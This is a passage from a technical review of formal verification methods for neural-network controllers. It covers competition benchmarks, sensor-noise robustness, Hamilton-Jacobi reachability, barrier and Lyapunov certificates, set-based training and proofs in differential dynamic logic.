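### An easy benchmark and two hard ones

In the cruise control benchmark, all four tools found a proof within a few seconds. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car. The front car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, and the rear car between 10 and 11. The front car then brakes, and for five seconds, or 50 control steps, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

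This property is easy to satisfy. If the rear car ignored the braking and held its speed, the gap after five seconds would still be about 67 metres from the worst permitted start, and the required gap is about 52. The verifier only has to show that the controller does not do much worse than a driver who fails to react, so the proof can succeed even if the verifier's sets are many metres too wide.

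The cart and pole is much harder, although it has fewer state variables (four). The controller must balance a pole on a cart by moving the cart along a rail. The cart starts up to 0.1 metres from the centre, with the pole up to 0.1 radians from upright. Between 8 and 10 seconds, the cart must stay within 0.001 metres of the centre, and the pole's angle and its rate of change must stay within 0.001 of zero. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the full 10 seconds take 500 control steps.

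With the benchmark's figures, a small uncorrected lean of the pole grows by about 11 percent per control step, or more than two hundredfold in a second. The controller corrects the lean, but wherever a verifier loses track of how the control input depends on the state, the computed set of states grows at least as fast as an uncorrected lean. The proof needs that set to shrink to a hundredth of its original width. Sasaki and colleagues likewise suspect that the high frequency of control steps makes the computed sets too loose.

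CORA found a proof only after its developers reduced every range in the initial set to 40 percent of its width, which leaves 2.6 percent of the volume across four variables. In 2024, a tool called GoTube returned a successful result on the full initial set within 40 seconds, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give GoTube's results a confidence level of 90 percent, so those results are not proofs.

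Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of spacecraft docking to the nonlinear formula for its speed limit, which no other benchmark has. For 40 steps of one second each, the spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 m/s plus a small allowance that grows with its distance from the target. The plant itself is linear, with four state variables, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

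The initial set probably contributes as well. At its worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 m/s, while the limit there is 0.403 m/s. Overestimating the speed by 2 percent therefore makes the proof fail immediately. When JuliaReach's developers halved the permitted initial velocities, the margin at that corner rose from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s, and the tool found a proof in seven seconds. CORA had the further problem that its computed set grew explosively over the 40 seconds. The simulated runs looked stable, which suggests loose bounds rather than an unsafe controller.

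### No errors in the readings

The competition's general model is ẋ = f(x, u(x)), where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes and u(x) is the network's output for the true state x. This model has no δ, and none of the twelve benchmark descriptions adds one. The cruise controller receives the actual gap and speeds, the docking controller the actual position and velocity, and VerticalCAS the actual difference in altitude.

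Verifying a controller over a wide initial set does not test it against sensor noise. In the cruise control benchmark, the verifier covers starting positions for the front car from 90 to 110 metres, but the controller receives the exact gap between the cars in every run. If the controller brings the states from different runs closer together, the range of readings also narrows after the first steps. New noise at each step would prevent that narrowing.

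Only the unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, has a continuing disturbance. It changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.0001 and does not act directly on the sensor readings. Even if it pushed in one direction for all ten seconds and the controller didn't correct for it, the speed would change by 0.001, while the goal region allows a speed range of 0.6.

Adding noise to these benchmarks could make some of the properties false, not just harder to prove. In the cart and pole benchmark, for example, the equations of motion don't depend on the cart's position along the rail. If the position sensor always reads 3 millimetres too high, the loop behaves as it would without the error, but shifted by 3 millimetres. A cart that would have settled within 1 millimetre of the centre now settles 2 to 4 millimetres away from it, which violates the property. No tool could prove this property for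 an error bound of 3 millimetres, so a noisy version of the benchmark would need a wider goal as well as a better verifier.

A separate competition, which tests networks in isolation, has included sensor noise. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark with controllers of 129 to 512 neurons that choose between a few fixed commands. The task is to determine whether bounded noise can change the command at one given state. If noise could not change the command at any state the system visits, the noisy loop would behave exactly like the noise-free one, and a noise-free proof would still hold. But a controller that chooses between commands has to switch somewhere, and near the switching point even a tiny error can change the command, so a closed-loop proof has to follow the system under both commands.

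Some methods, including the one by Everett and colleagues, accept noisy readings, but the ARCH benchmarks don't test this ability. We therefore can't use the successes or the two open cases to judge what Wang and colleagues claimed about attacks and noise in 2021. The results do suggest that noise-free analysis has advanced a good deal. Wang and colleagues covered 15 control steps of a three-variable system from a box at most 0.01 wide. CORA now covers 50 steps of the quadrotor from a box 0.8 wide in six of its twelve variables. The systems differ, so the comparison is only a rough indication of progress.

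### Judging a claim that a controller is "verified"

Two papers can both report verifying the same controller but prove very different things. The size of the initial set is the easiest difference to overlook. JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor's property if the six uncertain variables start within 0.004 of zero, instead of the full problem's 0.4. The smaller set has a hundredth of the width in each variable and a trillionth of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues count the full problem as open for JuliaReach and mark CORA's proof for the cart and pole with an asterisk, but a summary could easily omit such qualifications.

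The horizon can matter just as much. In the cruise control benchmark, the rear car that ignores the braking keeps a sufficient gap for the full five seconds, but the gap falls below the limit before the seventh. A five-second proof would therefore be valid for a controller that fails within the next two seconds. Converting the horizon into control steps also helps, because five seconds is 50 steps in cruise control but 250 in pole balancing.

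To learn what a result shows about noise and attacks, the reader has to find the perturbation bound and check where the error enters and whether it can change over time. In the unicycle benchmark, the error is in the plant's acceleration rather than in a sensor. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, which makes little difference because the error is so small. With larger errors, whether the error is constant or changing can matter a great deal, as it did for the overreacting pump controller.

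The model should also match the way the controller runs. The single pendulum's controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and in 2026 three tools proved that it brings the pendulum into the required range within half a second. Immrax found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late when the same network acts in continuous feedback. Both results are correct for their own models. A digital controller normally reads its sensors at intervals, so neither a proof nor a refutation for continuous feedback automatically applies to it.

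A safety result can also depend on what a tool assumes about people or other machines in the loop. The VerticalCAS property should hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose, and most advisories leave three choices. Tools that cannot follow all three may assume that the pilot always takes the middle one, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under the first assumption and refuted it under the second, so their proofs apply only to a pilot who always picks the middle value. Even the second, more pessimistic assumption doesn't cover every sequence of choices, because a choice that looks harmless now may lead to worse advice later.

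Finally, finding the settings may have taken a long time. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5, and for the unicycle its developers split one variable into three parts and another into seven, and left the other two whole. This doesn't make the proofs less valid, because a sound method can't prove a false property under any settings. But the published times cover only the final runs, so they are little help in estimating how long someone with a new controller would need to find settings that work.

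## Computing the unsafe states on a grid

Set-based tools follow the permitted initial states forward and check whether they reach the unsafe region. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* instead gives every state a number, the smallest safety margin that disturbances can force on a system starting there. States with a positive number are safe to start from. The method stores these numbers on a grid, so it doesn't have to enclose sets in simpler shapes, but the grid becomes enormous once the plant has more than a few state variables.

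### The value function

The overreacting pump controller, x⁺ = −0.5x − 1.5δ with sensor errors δ of up to 10 mg/dl, is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose that glucose 25 or more from its target is unsafe. The margin in state x is then l(x) = 25 − |x|. Let V(x, k) be the smallest margin over the next k steps if every sensor error does as much harm as possible. With no steps left, V equals l. Each additional step gives

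V(x, k+1) = min{ l(x), min over δ of V(−0.5x − 1.5δ, k) },

because the smallest margin occurs either now or later. The worst error moves glucose to a distance of 0.5|x| + 15 from the target, so the values are:

| Steps left | V for \|x\| below 25 | Unsafe starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 − \|x\| | 25 or more from target |
| 1 | 10 − 0.5\|x\| | 20 or more |
| 2 | 2.5 − 0.25\|x\| | 10 or more |
| 3 | −1.25 − 0.125\|x\| | all |

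Even a patient who starts exactly on target can end up 1.25 past the limit after three steps, because errors of 10, −10 and 10 move glucose to −15, 22.5 and then −26.25. If the limit were 35, the boundary would never move, since the worst error takes a patient from 35 away from the target to 32.5 away. The calculation would then prove safety for all time.

For a plant that moves continuously, V(x, t) is the smallest margin between time t and the horizon T, when the controller does its best and the disturbance w its worst. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the equation for a system without disturbances. With disturbances, it becomes

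min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x) and H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

f gives the velocity of the state, and ∇V lists how fast V rises in each direction, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes because the state moves. At every state and time, one of the two terms in the outer minimum is zero. If l(x) − V is zero, the system is now as close to failure as it will get. Otherwise it will get closer later, and V stays constant along the run that leads to the closest point. A solver starts from the known values of V at time T and works backward, estimating ∇V from the differences in V between neighbouring grid points.

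### Fixing the controller

The standard equation assumes the controller knows the true state x when it chooses u, so a sensor error can't be treated as just another disturbance. In the simplified pump model, a controller that knew x could set u = x and reach the target exactly, whatever the sensor error.

Lin and colleagues avoid the difficulty by verifying a controller that already exists. With a fixed controller κ there is no maximum over u left to compute, and the Hamiltonian H becomes

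H = min over w and δ of ∇V · f(x, κ(x + δ), w).

RoVer-CoRe treats the error as another input the adversary controls, so existing solvers can handle the equation. Like immrax, it models a controller that reacts continuously instead of at intervals, and it lets the error change at any instant.

The remaining problem is to find the worst δ at every grid point, which can be done exactly for a simple controller. In the aircraft taxiing study, the turn rate is u = tan(a·p̂ + b·θ̂), where p̂ and θ̂ are the measured distance from the centreline and the measured heading, and a and b are both negative. The turn rate enters H only through the product β·u, where β is the rate at which V rises with heading. If β is positive, the adversary therefore makes u as low as possible. Because the tangent is increasing over the relevant range and a and b are negative, it does this by choosing the largest permitted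 positive error in both measurements. If β is negative, it chooses the largest permitted negative errors.

No such shortcut exists for a neural network. At each grid point, Lin and colleagues use the network verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the controller's output over all permitted readings, then let the adversary pick any output within those bounds. This can only lower H, and therefore V, so the computed unsafe set may be too large but not too small, apart from grid errors. For a plant with one control input, the only loss of precision from this step comes from looseness in α,β-CROWN's bounds. With several inputs, the adversary can also combine extreme values that no single reading would produce together.

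This arrangement has a large advantage over following sets forward, because the verifier relaxes the network only over the sensor error around one state rather than over the whole reachable set. In the small loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7(x + δ), with a noise bound ε of 0.12, the assumed relaxation error of 0.5(r + ε)² made the computed radius r grow without limit. Relaxing the controller at one state at a time reduces that error to 0.5ε², and the radius then settles at 0.182, close to the true value of 0.168.

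### The taxiing aircraft

The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from the images of a camera on the wing. The state has three variables, and the grid has 101 points for each, or about a million in total. Computing one value function took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. (The distance travelled along the runway affects neither the other two variables nor safety, so the problem is really two-dimensional.)

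Lin and colleagues found the limit mentioned earlier by repeating the calculation with wider and wider error bounds. At that limit, the bounds contain 99.68 percent of the errors on the test images. At 99.7 percent, the same controller was unsafe. The limit of the proof is therefore far into the tail of the error distribution, where a few unusual images determine how wide the bounds must be.

The figure is a share of images, not a probability that the aircraft stays on the runway. All the images came from one flight simulator, and rain, low sun or a different runway could cause larger errors for many images in a row. This controller performs badly under persistent errors. With gains of a = −0.013 and b = −0.44, a constant heading error shifts where the aircraft settles by about 34 metres per radian. An error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) moves it 3.4 metres off the centreline, and an error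 of 0.3 radians puts it off the runway.

The test images may also include too few of the situations that matter most. When an aircraft has already drifted 8 metres sideways, its camera views the runway from an unusual angle, and the network may be less accurate there than it is overall, but the proof assumes the same error bounds everywhere.

Because each calculation is fast, Lin and colleagues could also repeat it for many values of a and b, and they found controllers that stay safe at 99.7 percent. If a is too large in magnitude, the aircraft overcorrects when its position estimate is wrong. If b is too large, the aircraft can drift off while its estimate shows it aligned with the runway.

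### The rover in the dark

The lunar rover steers around obstacles, and its position error grows for as long as its headlights stay off. Because the error bound depends on time, the bounds on the controller's output do too. The grid therefore has to cover time as well as the three state variables, with 100 points for each, or 100 million in total. Lin and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN at all of these points in about 30 minutes. Solving for the value function took another 20 seconds.

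The analysis covered two controllers: a planner stored as a table on a grid, and a neural network trained to imitate it. Checking the table's entries gives the planner's worst error exactly. The network's unsafe sets were consistently larger than the planner's, partly because it imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its output are loose. The exact analysis of the planner also provides counterexamples, because it identifies the errors that cause each collision. The analysis of the network doesn't, because the adversary picks any output within the bounds, and there may be no permitted error that produces it.

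For comparison, they simulated the planner 10,000 times from every grid state with random errors. The estimated margins changed little after the first thousand runs, but the simulations still missed many states that the exact analysis had identified as unsafe. Even over three steps, a violation can require a rare combination of errors. In the pump example, glucose that starts on target passes the limit of 25 only if all three errors are close to their extremes and alternate in sign. With uniformly random errors, this happens about once in 5,200 runs.

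The value function also helps determine when the rover should turn on its headlights. For each state, Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can drive in the dark before the growing error could take it to a state where even perfect readings would not keep it safe. The rover turns its lights on just before that time runs out, slightly earlier with the network than with the planner.

### Comparison with a set-based tool

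Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, the 2023 version of the star-set tool. The test used a single round obstacle, a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and constant error bounds of 0.5 metres in each direction and 0.1 radians of heading. Both tools computed the set of states from which the rover might hit the obstacle within a given time. Volumes are in square metres times radians:

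| Horizon in seconds | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect, which accumulates because NNV enclosed its sets in boxes at every step. The last column, which is not in their paper, suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Both tools' sets include the obstacle, which has a volume of 19.7 (an area of π times 2π radians of heading). When that volume is subtracted from both, NNV's set is about four times as large as the other tool's from the start, and the ratio doesn't rise. The absolute gap still grows, from 24 to 250.

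NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while RoVer-CoRe took 27 seconds on one graphics processor, but the hardware differs too much to compare these times fairly. Removing the boxes from NNV's calculation reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0, but the number of sets then grew exponentially, making longer horizons infeasible. Other set-based tools might have come closer, since NNV was far slower than CROWN-Reach on the pendulum in the 2025 competition. The task also favours a grid, because a set-based tool normally has to prove only one initial set safe, which can be much easier than mapping every unsafe state.

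### Errors of the grid itself

A grid avoids the wrapping effect but introduces its own errors, because the solver computes V only at the grid points and estimates its slope between them. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) points out that the usual solvers generally ignore this error. The computed unsafe set becomes exact only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, so on any actual grid it may be too small.

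RoVer-CoRe used a solver of this usual kind, so its proofs are valid only up to the grid error. This error matters most when the margin is thin, as in the taxiing study. There, the grid points are 0.22 metres and about 0.01 radians apart, and the controller goes from safe to unsafe between 99.68 and 99.7 percent coverage. Without a bound on the grid error, nobody can be sure whether 99.68 percent is above or below the true threshold.

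Tabbara and colleagues remove this doubt for systems that move in discrete steps. They divide the state space into cells and bound where the system can go in one step from anywhere in each cell. A cell counts as safe only if every cell reachable within this bound is also safe. A complementary calculation finds cells that are certainly unsafe. They then split the undecided cells into smaller ones and repeat the analysis.

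A sound grid over-approximates the unsafe states. In the pump example with a limit of 25, suppose the cells are 4 mg/dl wide. The cell from 24 to 28 contains unsafe states, so the method has to treat the whole cell as unsafe. After one step, every cell from 16 upward might lead there, and after two steps every cell might, although patients within 10 of the target are in fact safe for two steps. With cells 2 mg/dl wide, the method can prove safety for patients within 6 of the target. A sound grid can therefore accumulate errors over time, as sets do, and finer cells reduce them.

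Tabbara and colleagues tested systems with two to five state variables whose state was known exactly. Their method should also work with fixed controllers and noisy readings, since a network verifier can bound the controller's output over a cell widened by the sensor error. But the cells must then be small compared with that error, or the relaxation becomes loose again.

### More state variables

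A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three state variables and a trillion for six, which takes 4 terabytes to store at four bytes per point. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ for n variables, and the solver also needs shorter time steps to stay stable. Wang, Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware. They kept their own five-variable example, a car on a race track, to 159 million grid points by using only 13 values for the speed and 17 for the turn rate.

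The twelve-variable quadrotor from the ARCH competition is too large for a grid, because even ten points per variable would make a trillion points. CORA, which computes with sets instead of grid points, proved the property specified for the quadrotor in 33 seconds. According to Wang, Cohen and colleagues, the computation needed for some set representations, such as zonotopes, grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

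The systems in the 2021 Cocktail study, however, have two, three and four state variables. With 100 points per variable, their grids would have ten thousand, a million and a hundred million points. The rover study bounded a network at a hundred million points in half an hour. The safe control rate would be the share of permitted initial states with a positive value. Lin and colleagues did not try these systems, and the unstable cart and pole might need a finer grid. Still, the calculation that was too slow for these systems with the tools of 2021 now looks feasible.

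Modeling sensing realistically quickly uses up the available dimensions. A typical estimator keeps a running estimate of the state and a covariance matrix that describes its uncertainty. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, include both in the state, which takes a car from three variables to nine. In their simulations, the car had to pass an obstacle while driving away from the beacon it used to determine its position. A standard Hamilton-Jacobi safety controller that treated the estimate as the true state collided in 61 percent of 2,000 runs, while their controller never collided. However, their guarantee is weaker than a proof for bounded errors. If the estimator describes its uncertainty correctly, the car is clear of the obstacle with a probability of at least 98.9 percent at each instant, but the guarantee does not cover the run as a whole.

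Nine variables are too many for a grid, so Paudel and Borquez train a neural network to represent V. They train it at random states and times until it nearly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there. The effort depends mainly on how complicated V is, and less on the number of variables. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 variables. They train backward from the horizon in short stretches of time and freeze each stretch before starting the next, so that later training can't change it. They also penalize the network more heavily for rating an unsafe state as safe than for the opposite mistake. Neither measure rules out such mistakes, and a small error at every sampled point doesn't guarantee a small error between the points.

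Some researchers have tried to restore the guarantee by verifying the trained network. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a solver for logical formulas to search for any state and time at which the network violates the equation by more than a chosen tolerance. If the solver finds one, training continues from there. If it proves that none exists, the error in V is bounded. For example, if the network is off by at most 0.01 at the horizon and violates the equation by at most 0.01 per second, its value five seconds earlier is off by at most 0.06, so every state with a computed value above 0.06 is certainly safe. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and Wei, 2024) reports verified value functions for all nine control tasks in its benchmark, but the networks had to be trained specifically to make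 verification faster.

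## Designing controllers and certificates that are easier to verify

A designer who can still change the controller can make the proof easier by training the network so that its bounds are tight, or by supplying a *certificate*. A certificate is a function of the state whose properties imply safety, so the proof doesn't have to follow the states over time.

### One condition in place of many steps

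A *barrier function* h is a certificate for safety. It is zero or positive at every permitted starting state and negative at every unsafe state. For a controller κ that acts in steps on the reading x + δ, the verifier then has to prove only that

h( f(x, κ(x + δ), w) ) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) ≥ 0 and every permitted δ and w.

Let C be the set of states where h is not negative. If the condition holds, every state in C leads to another state in C, so C is an invariant set and the system stays safe indefinitely. The version for continuous motion, which Li and colleagues state without the reading error, becomes

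∇h(x) · f(x, κ(x + δ), w) ≥ −αh(x), with α > 0.

At the edge of C, where h is zero, this forbids any outward movement.

The small loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7(x + δ), with errors |δ| ≤ 0.12, shows the advantage. With h(x) = 0.2 − |x|, the set C is the interval [−0.2, 0.2]. The true next state is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.184 from zero, but the assumed relaxation error of 0.5(r + ε)² adds 0.051, which raises the computed bound to 0.235, outside C. If the verifier splits the range of readings in half, the relaxation error drops to 0.013 and the bound to 0.197, which is inside C. Solving two subproblems therefore proves safety for all time, whereas the forward analysis had to repeat the split at every step.

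Error doesn't accumulate, because the verifier always starts from C rather than from a set it computed in an earlier step. Looseness within the step can still make the proof fail.

Branch and bound is still necessary, and it now has to cover states and errors together. With four state variables and four readings, halving every range gives 256 boxes instead of 16. With twelve of each, it gives about 17 million instead of 4,096. Leaving the range of errors whole saves work only if the margin is large enough to absorb the relaxation error that remains. Suppose the verifier tries to prove that the interval of radius 0.17 is invariant. The true next state stays within 0.169, which leaves a margin of 0.001. However finely the verifier cuts up x, an uncut error range leaves a relaxation error of 0.5 × 0.12² = 0.0072, which exceeds the margin, so the verifier has to cut the range of readings instead,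 into seven pieces.

Someone also has to find a suitable h. In Moore's frictionless oscillator, every state circles the origin at a constant distance, so a disc centered there is invariant, but a square is not, because states that start at its corners move out past its sides. Subdividing the square more finely cannot make the check succeed. A failed check can therefore mean that the bound is loose, that the system is unsafe, or that the system is safe but h was a poor choice.

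### An invariant range for a persistent attack

A simple way to find C is to guess how far the readings can stray and test whether the guess confirms itself. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, applied this idea to an attacker who can falsify the readings at every step, forever, within a fixed bound. Their plant is linear, with an allowance for bounded modelling errors. The method works as follows:

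1. Guess a limit for the readings.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the control inputs that readings within this limit can produce.
3. Calculate how far those inputs, together with the worst attack and modelling error, could ever drive the readings.
4. If the result is within the guess, stop. Otherwise use the result, enlarged by a millionth, as the next guess, and give up after 200 rounds.

A successful guess amounts to a proof by induction. If all readings so far are within the limit, then all control inputs so far are within their bounds, so the next reading is within the limit too.

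Step 3 adds up the effects that all past inputs can still have on the present reading. For an unstable plant this sum is infinite, so Wang, Weng and Daniel first move a linear part of the controller into the plant. In the small loop, this leaves x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.7δ + e, where e is the rest of the controller's output and is at most 0.5(r + ε)². The effect of an input halves at every step, so the total is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the largest input, and the radius has to satisfy

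r ≥ 2(0.7ε + 0.5(r + ε)²).

With ε = 0.10, the guesses rise from 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.23 and approach 0.3, the radius that the step-by-step analysis reached. With ε = 0.12, they rise without limit. The sum is exact for a linear plant, so the method avoids the wrapping effect, but it can't compensate for loose bounds on the controller.

Wang, Weng and Daniel tested the method on a cart that balances a pole, with a small ReLU network as the controller and an attack on the measured angle of the pole. It certified attacks up to 5.3 times as large as a standard robust-control method could, even though they gave the standard method a favourable estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. The attacks were still tiny. The largest certified error in that comparison was about 0.07 degrees, with the pole allowed to lean by 0.7 degrees.

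That comparison used a linearized model of the cart, and the published theorem assumes the system starts in perfect balance, although Wang, Weng and Daniel expect it to extend easily to other starting states. The theorem shows that the state stays within limits, but not that it returns to balance once the attack ends. In a further experiment, they learned a model of the plant from simulated runs and estimated the modelling error by resampling the data. With 100 runs, the attacks that the controller was certified to withstand were nearly as large as with the true linearized model. But the proof holds only if the estimated error is at least as large as the true error, which is likely but not guaranteed with this method.

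### Checking certificates with α,β-CROWN

For nonlinear plants, researchers often train a network to serve as the certificate and verify it afterwards. Many of these certificates are *Lyapunov functions*, which are zero at the target and positive elsewhere. A Lyapunov function V must also fall by at least a fixed fraction c at every step, so the state has to approach the target. Persistent sensor noise makes it impossible for V to fall at every step. In the small loop, for example, a state exactly on target moves to −0.7δ, so V rises from zero.

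Li and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition for bounded disturbances:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − c)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) is at most v.

If V(x) and v/c are both at most ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − c)ρ + v ≤ ρ, so the state never leaves the region where V ≤ ρ. Li and colleagues describe w as a disturbance, but it can include the sensor error because the argument uses only the closed loop as a whole. For the small loop, V = |x|, c = 0.5 and v = 0.084 give a radius of 0.168, which is exact.

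The region V ≤ ρ is usually curved, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Requiring the condition to hold throughout a surrounding box would often reject a valid certificate, because V may rise in the corners. Li and colleagues instead have the verifier check that, for every state x in the box, either V(x) > ρ, or V changes as required and the next state is still in the box. The verifier splits the box into pieces, and a piece passes once the bounds establish one of these alternatives for the whole piece. Pieces far outside the region pass immediately, so most of the splitting happens along the region's edge and wherever V barely meets the requirement.

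The area around the target is also hard to verify because both sides of the inequality approach zero there, so even a very small relaxation error makes the proof fail. In continuous time, Li and colleagues exclude a small inner region and prove that every run enters it and stays there. This does not prove that the state ever settles exactly on the target.

The tutorial gives little evidence of how far this approach scales. Its worked certificate examples have two state variables, and the verifier stops after 360 seconds by default. The only speed comparison is for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a model that normally has six state variables. Li and colleagues report that comparison as a ratio, without absolute times. An independent error in each of six readings would double the number of dimensions the verifier has to search.

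### Using failed proofs in training

A network trained on random states will usually violate the certificate condition somewhere, since even a small error rate on test data leaves many states that violate it. In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, as in the CARe method for value functions, a search or a verifier looks for these states, and training continues with them added to the data until the search or verifier finds no more. According to Li and colleagues, this typically needs a carefully chosen starting point, and the final network may still be hard to verify.

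*Certified training* uses the verifier's bounds directly. Suppose the condition is F(x) > 0. For each box of states, α,β-CROWN computes a guaranteed lower bound on F. This bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so training can raise it. The training loss is the average amount by which the bounds fall below zero. If training can't raise the bound for some box above zero, the method replaces that box in the training set with its two halves. The loss can still include an extra term for counterexamples.

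This loss penalizes loose bounds as well as real violations. Between the two small networks that computed the same capped dose, training on interval bounds would favour 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)), because interval arithmetic is exact for it. For the quadrotor, the model from certified training took a fifth as long to verify as the one trained on counterexamples alone.

### Set-based reinforcement learning

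Sensor error can enter the training in the same way. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extends a common method in which one network, the *actor*, controls the plant and a second, the *critic*, estimates the future reward of each action. At every step, the extended method surrounds the current state with a box of possible readings and passes the box through the actor as a zonotope. The centre of the resulting set of actions drives the simulated plant. Training moves this centre towards actions that the critic rates highly and shrinks the set by penalizing the logarithm of its width.

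Adversarial training, as in the Cocktail study, instead uses one harmful reading at a time. It improves the controller's response to the errors the attack finds, but may leave other errors just as harmful.

Shrinking the set of actions doesn't always help, however. Suppose the controller in the small loop has an adjustable gain k, so that x⁺ = 1.2x − k(x + δ). Lowering k from 0.7 to 0.3 makes the control input less than half as sensitive to the sensor error. But the plant is unstable and now gets too little correction, so the state can stray up to 3ε from zero instead of 1.4ε. The reward has to counteract the penalty, and the designer has to choose how to weight the two.

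Wendl and colleagues tested four systems with formal verification: a quadrotor that moves only up and down (two state variables), a pendulum (two), a robot that steers around an obstacle (four), and a quadrotor in a vertical plane (six). The actors have hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Training used a perturbation bound of 0.1 in every variable, whatever its unit, so for the first quadrotor the bound is 0.1 metres of altitude and 0.1 metres per second of speed.

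For each controller, CORA computed the reachable sets with a new reading error at every time step, over three seconds for the quadrotors and the pendulum and eight seconds for the robot. Wendl and colleagues then calculated the lowest total reward that any run inside those sets could receive, which they call the *verified performance*. It falls if the controller is sensitive to errors, but also if CORA's bounds are loose.

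The set-trained controllers remained verifiable under perturbations up to nine times as large as the others could tolerate. On the simpler quadrotor, they remained verifiable at a perturbation bound of 0.15, beyond the range used in training. Controllers trained against either of two simpler attacks did better than ordinary ones under the attack they had trained against, but their verified performance was no better. A third kind of adversarial training didn't improve verified performance either. Wendl and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects only against the attack used in training. The evidence fits that explanation, but a robust network could also have a low guaranteed minimum if it is hard to bound.

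These experiments are directly relevant to the claim from 2021, because the errors enter through the sensor readings and change at every step. They show that formal analysis under sensor noise is feasible for some small systems, at least with controllers trained for the purpose. But each calculation covers only one starting state, and the safe control rate would require a result for every permitted starting state.

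The benefit of set-based training doesn't seem limited to the tool used for it. In the ARCH navigation benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the set-trained robot controller quickly, but JuliaReach failed on the conventionally trained one. NNV also failed on the conventionally trained controller but verified the set-trained one in 32 minutes.

The robust controllers are more cautious. The set-trained quadrotor climbs more slowly and reaches its target later, so with little or no noise it can perform worse than an ordinary controller. Penalizing the size of the set more heavily widens this performance gap, and a very heavy penalty slows learning or stops it from converging. On the three simpler systems, training with sets passed through the actor alone took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary training, and passing them through the critic as well took four to five times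 as long.

For a one-legged hopping robot, training took almost eight times as long, and no available tool could compute reachable sets, so Wendl and colleagues could show only that the controller did well in 200 runs with random noise and 50 under attack. Set-based training makes the network smoother and its bounds tighter, but a guarantee about the plant still requires a verifier to analyze the loop.

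### Proofs for unlimited time in differential dynamic logic

Instead of training a certificate, designers can reuse a safety proof that doesn't mention the network. Such a proof can be written in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for proving statements about programs that mix control decisions with differential equations. The proof covers a *control envelope*, a rule that allows many actions in each state, and the guarantee holds for any network that always picks an allowed action.

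Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a deliberately simple car. Its position p must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0. Between two decisions the car moves in a straight line from p to p + Tv at most, and both ends are positive. The car is therefore still at a positive position when the next decision comes, and the argument repeats forever. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks such proofs. To verify a network N, it is then enough to show that

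p + T·N(p) > 0 for every p > 0.

This condition contains no horizon and no differential equation, so it can go to a network verifier.

With an unreliable position sensor, the condition becomes p + T·N(p + δ) > 0 for every permitted error δ. If T is one second and the sensor can be off by half a metre, a reading of 2 metres means the car may be only 1.5 metres from the limit. The network then has to keep any backward speed below 1.5 metres per second instead of 2.

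Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but realistic envelopes lead to nonlinear ones. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) encloses the nonlinear conditions between linear pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, the tool checks the original condition in the surrounding region, where a ReLU network is linear. This check removes false alarms and makes the method complete. In the worst case, the running time is exponential in the number of neurons and doubly exponential in the number of inputs.

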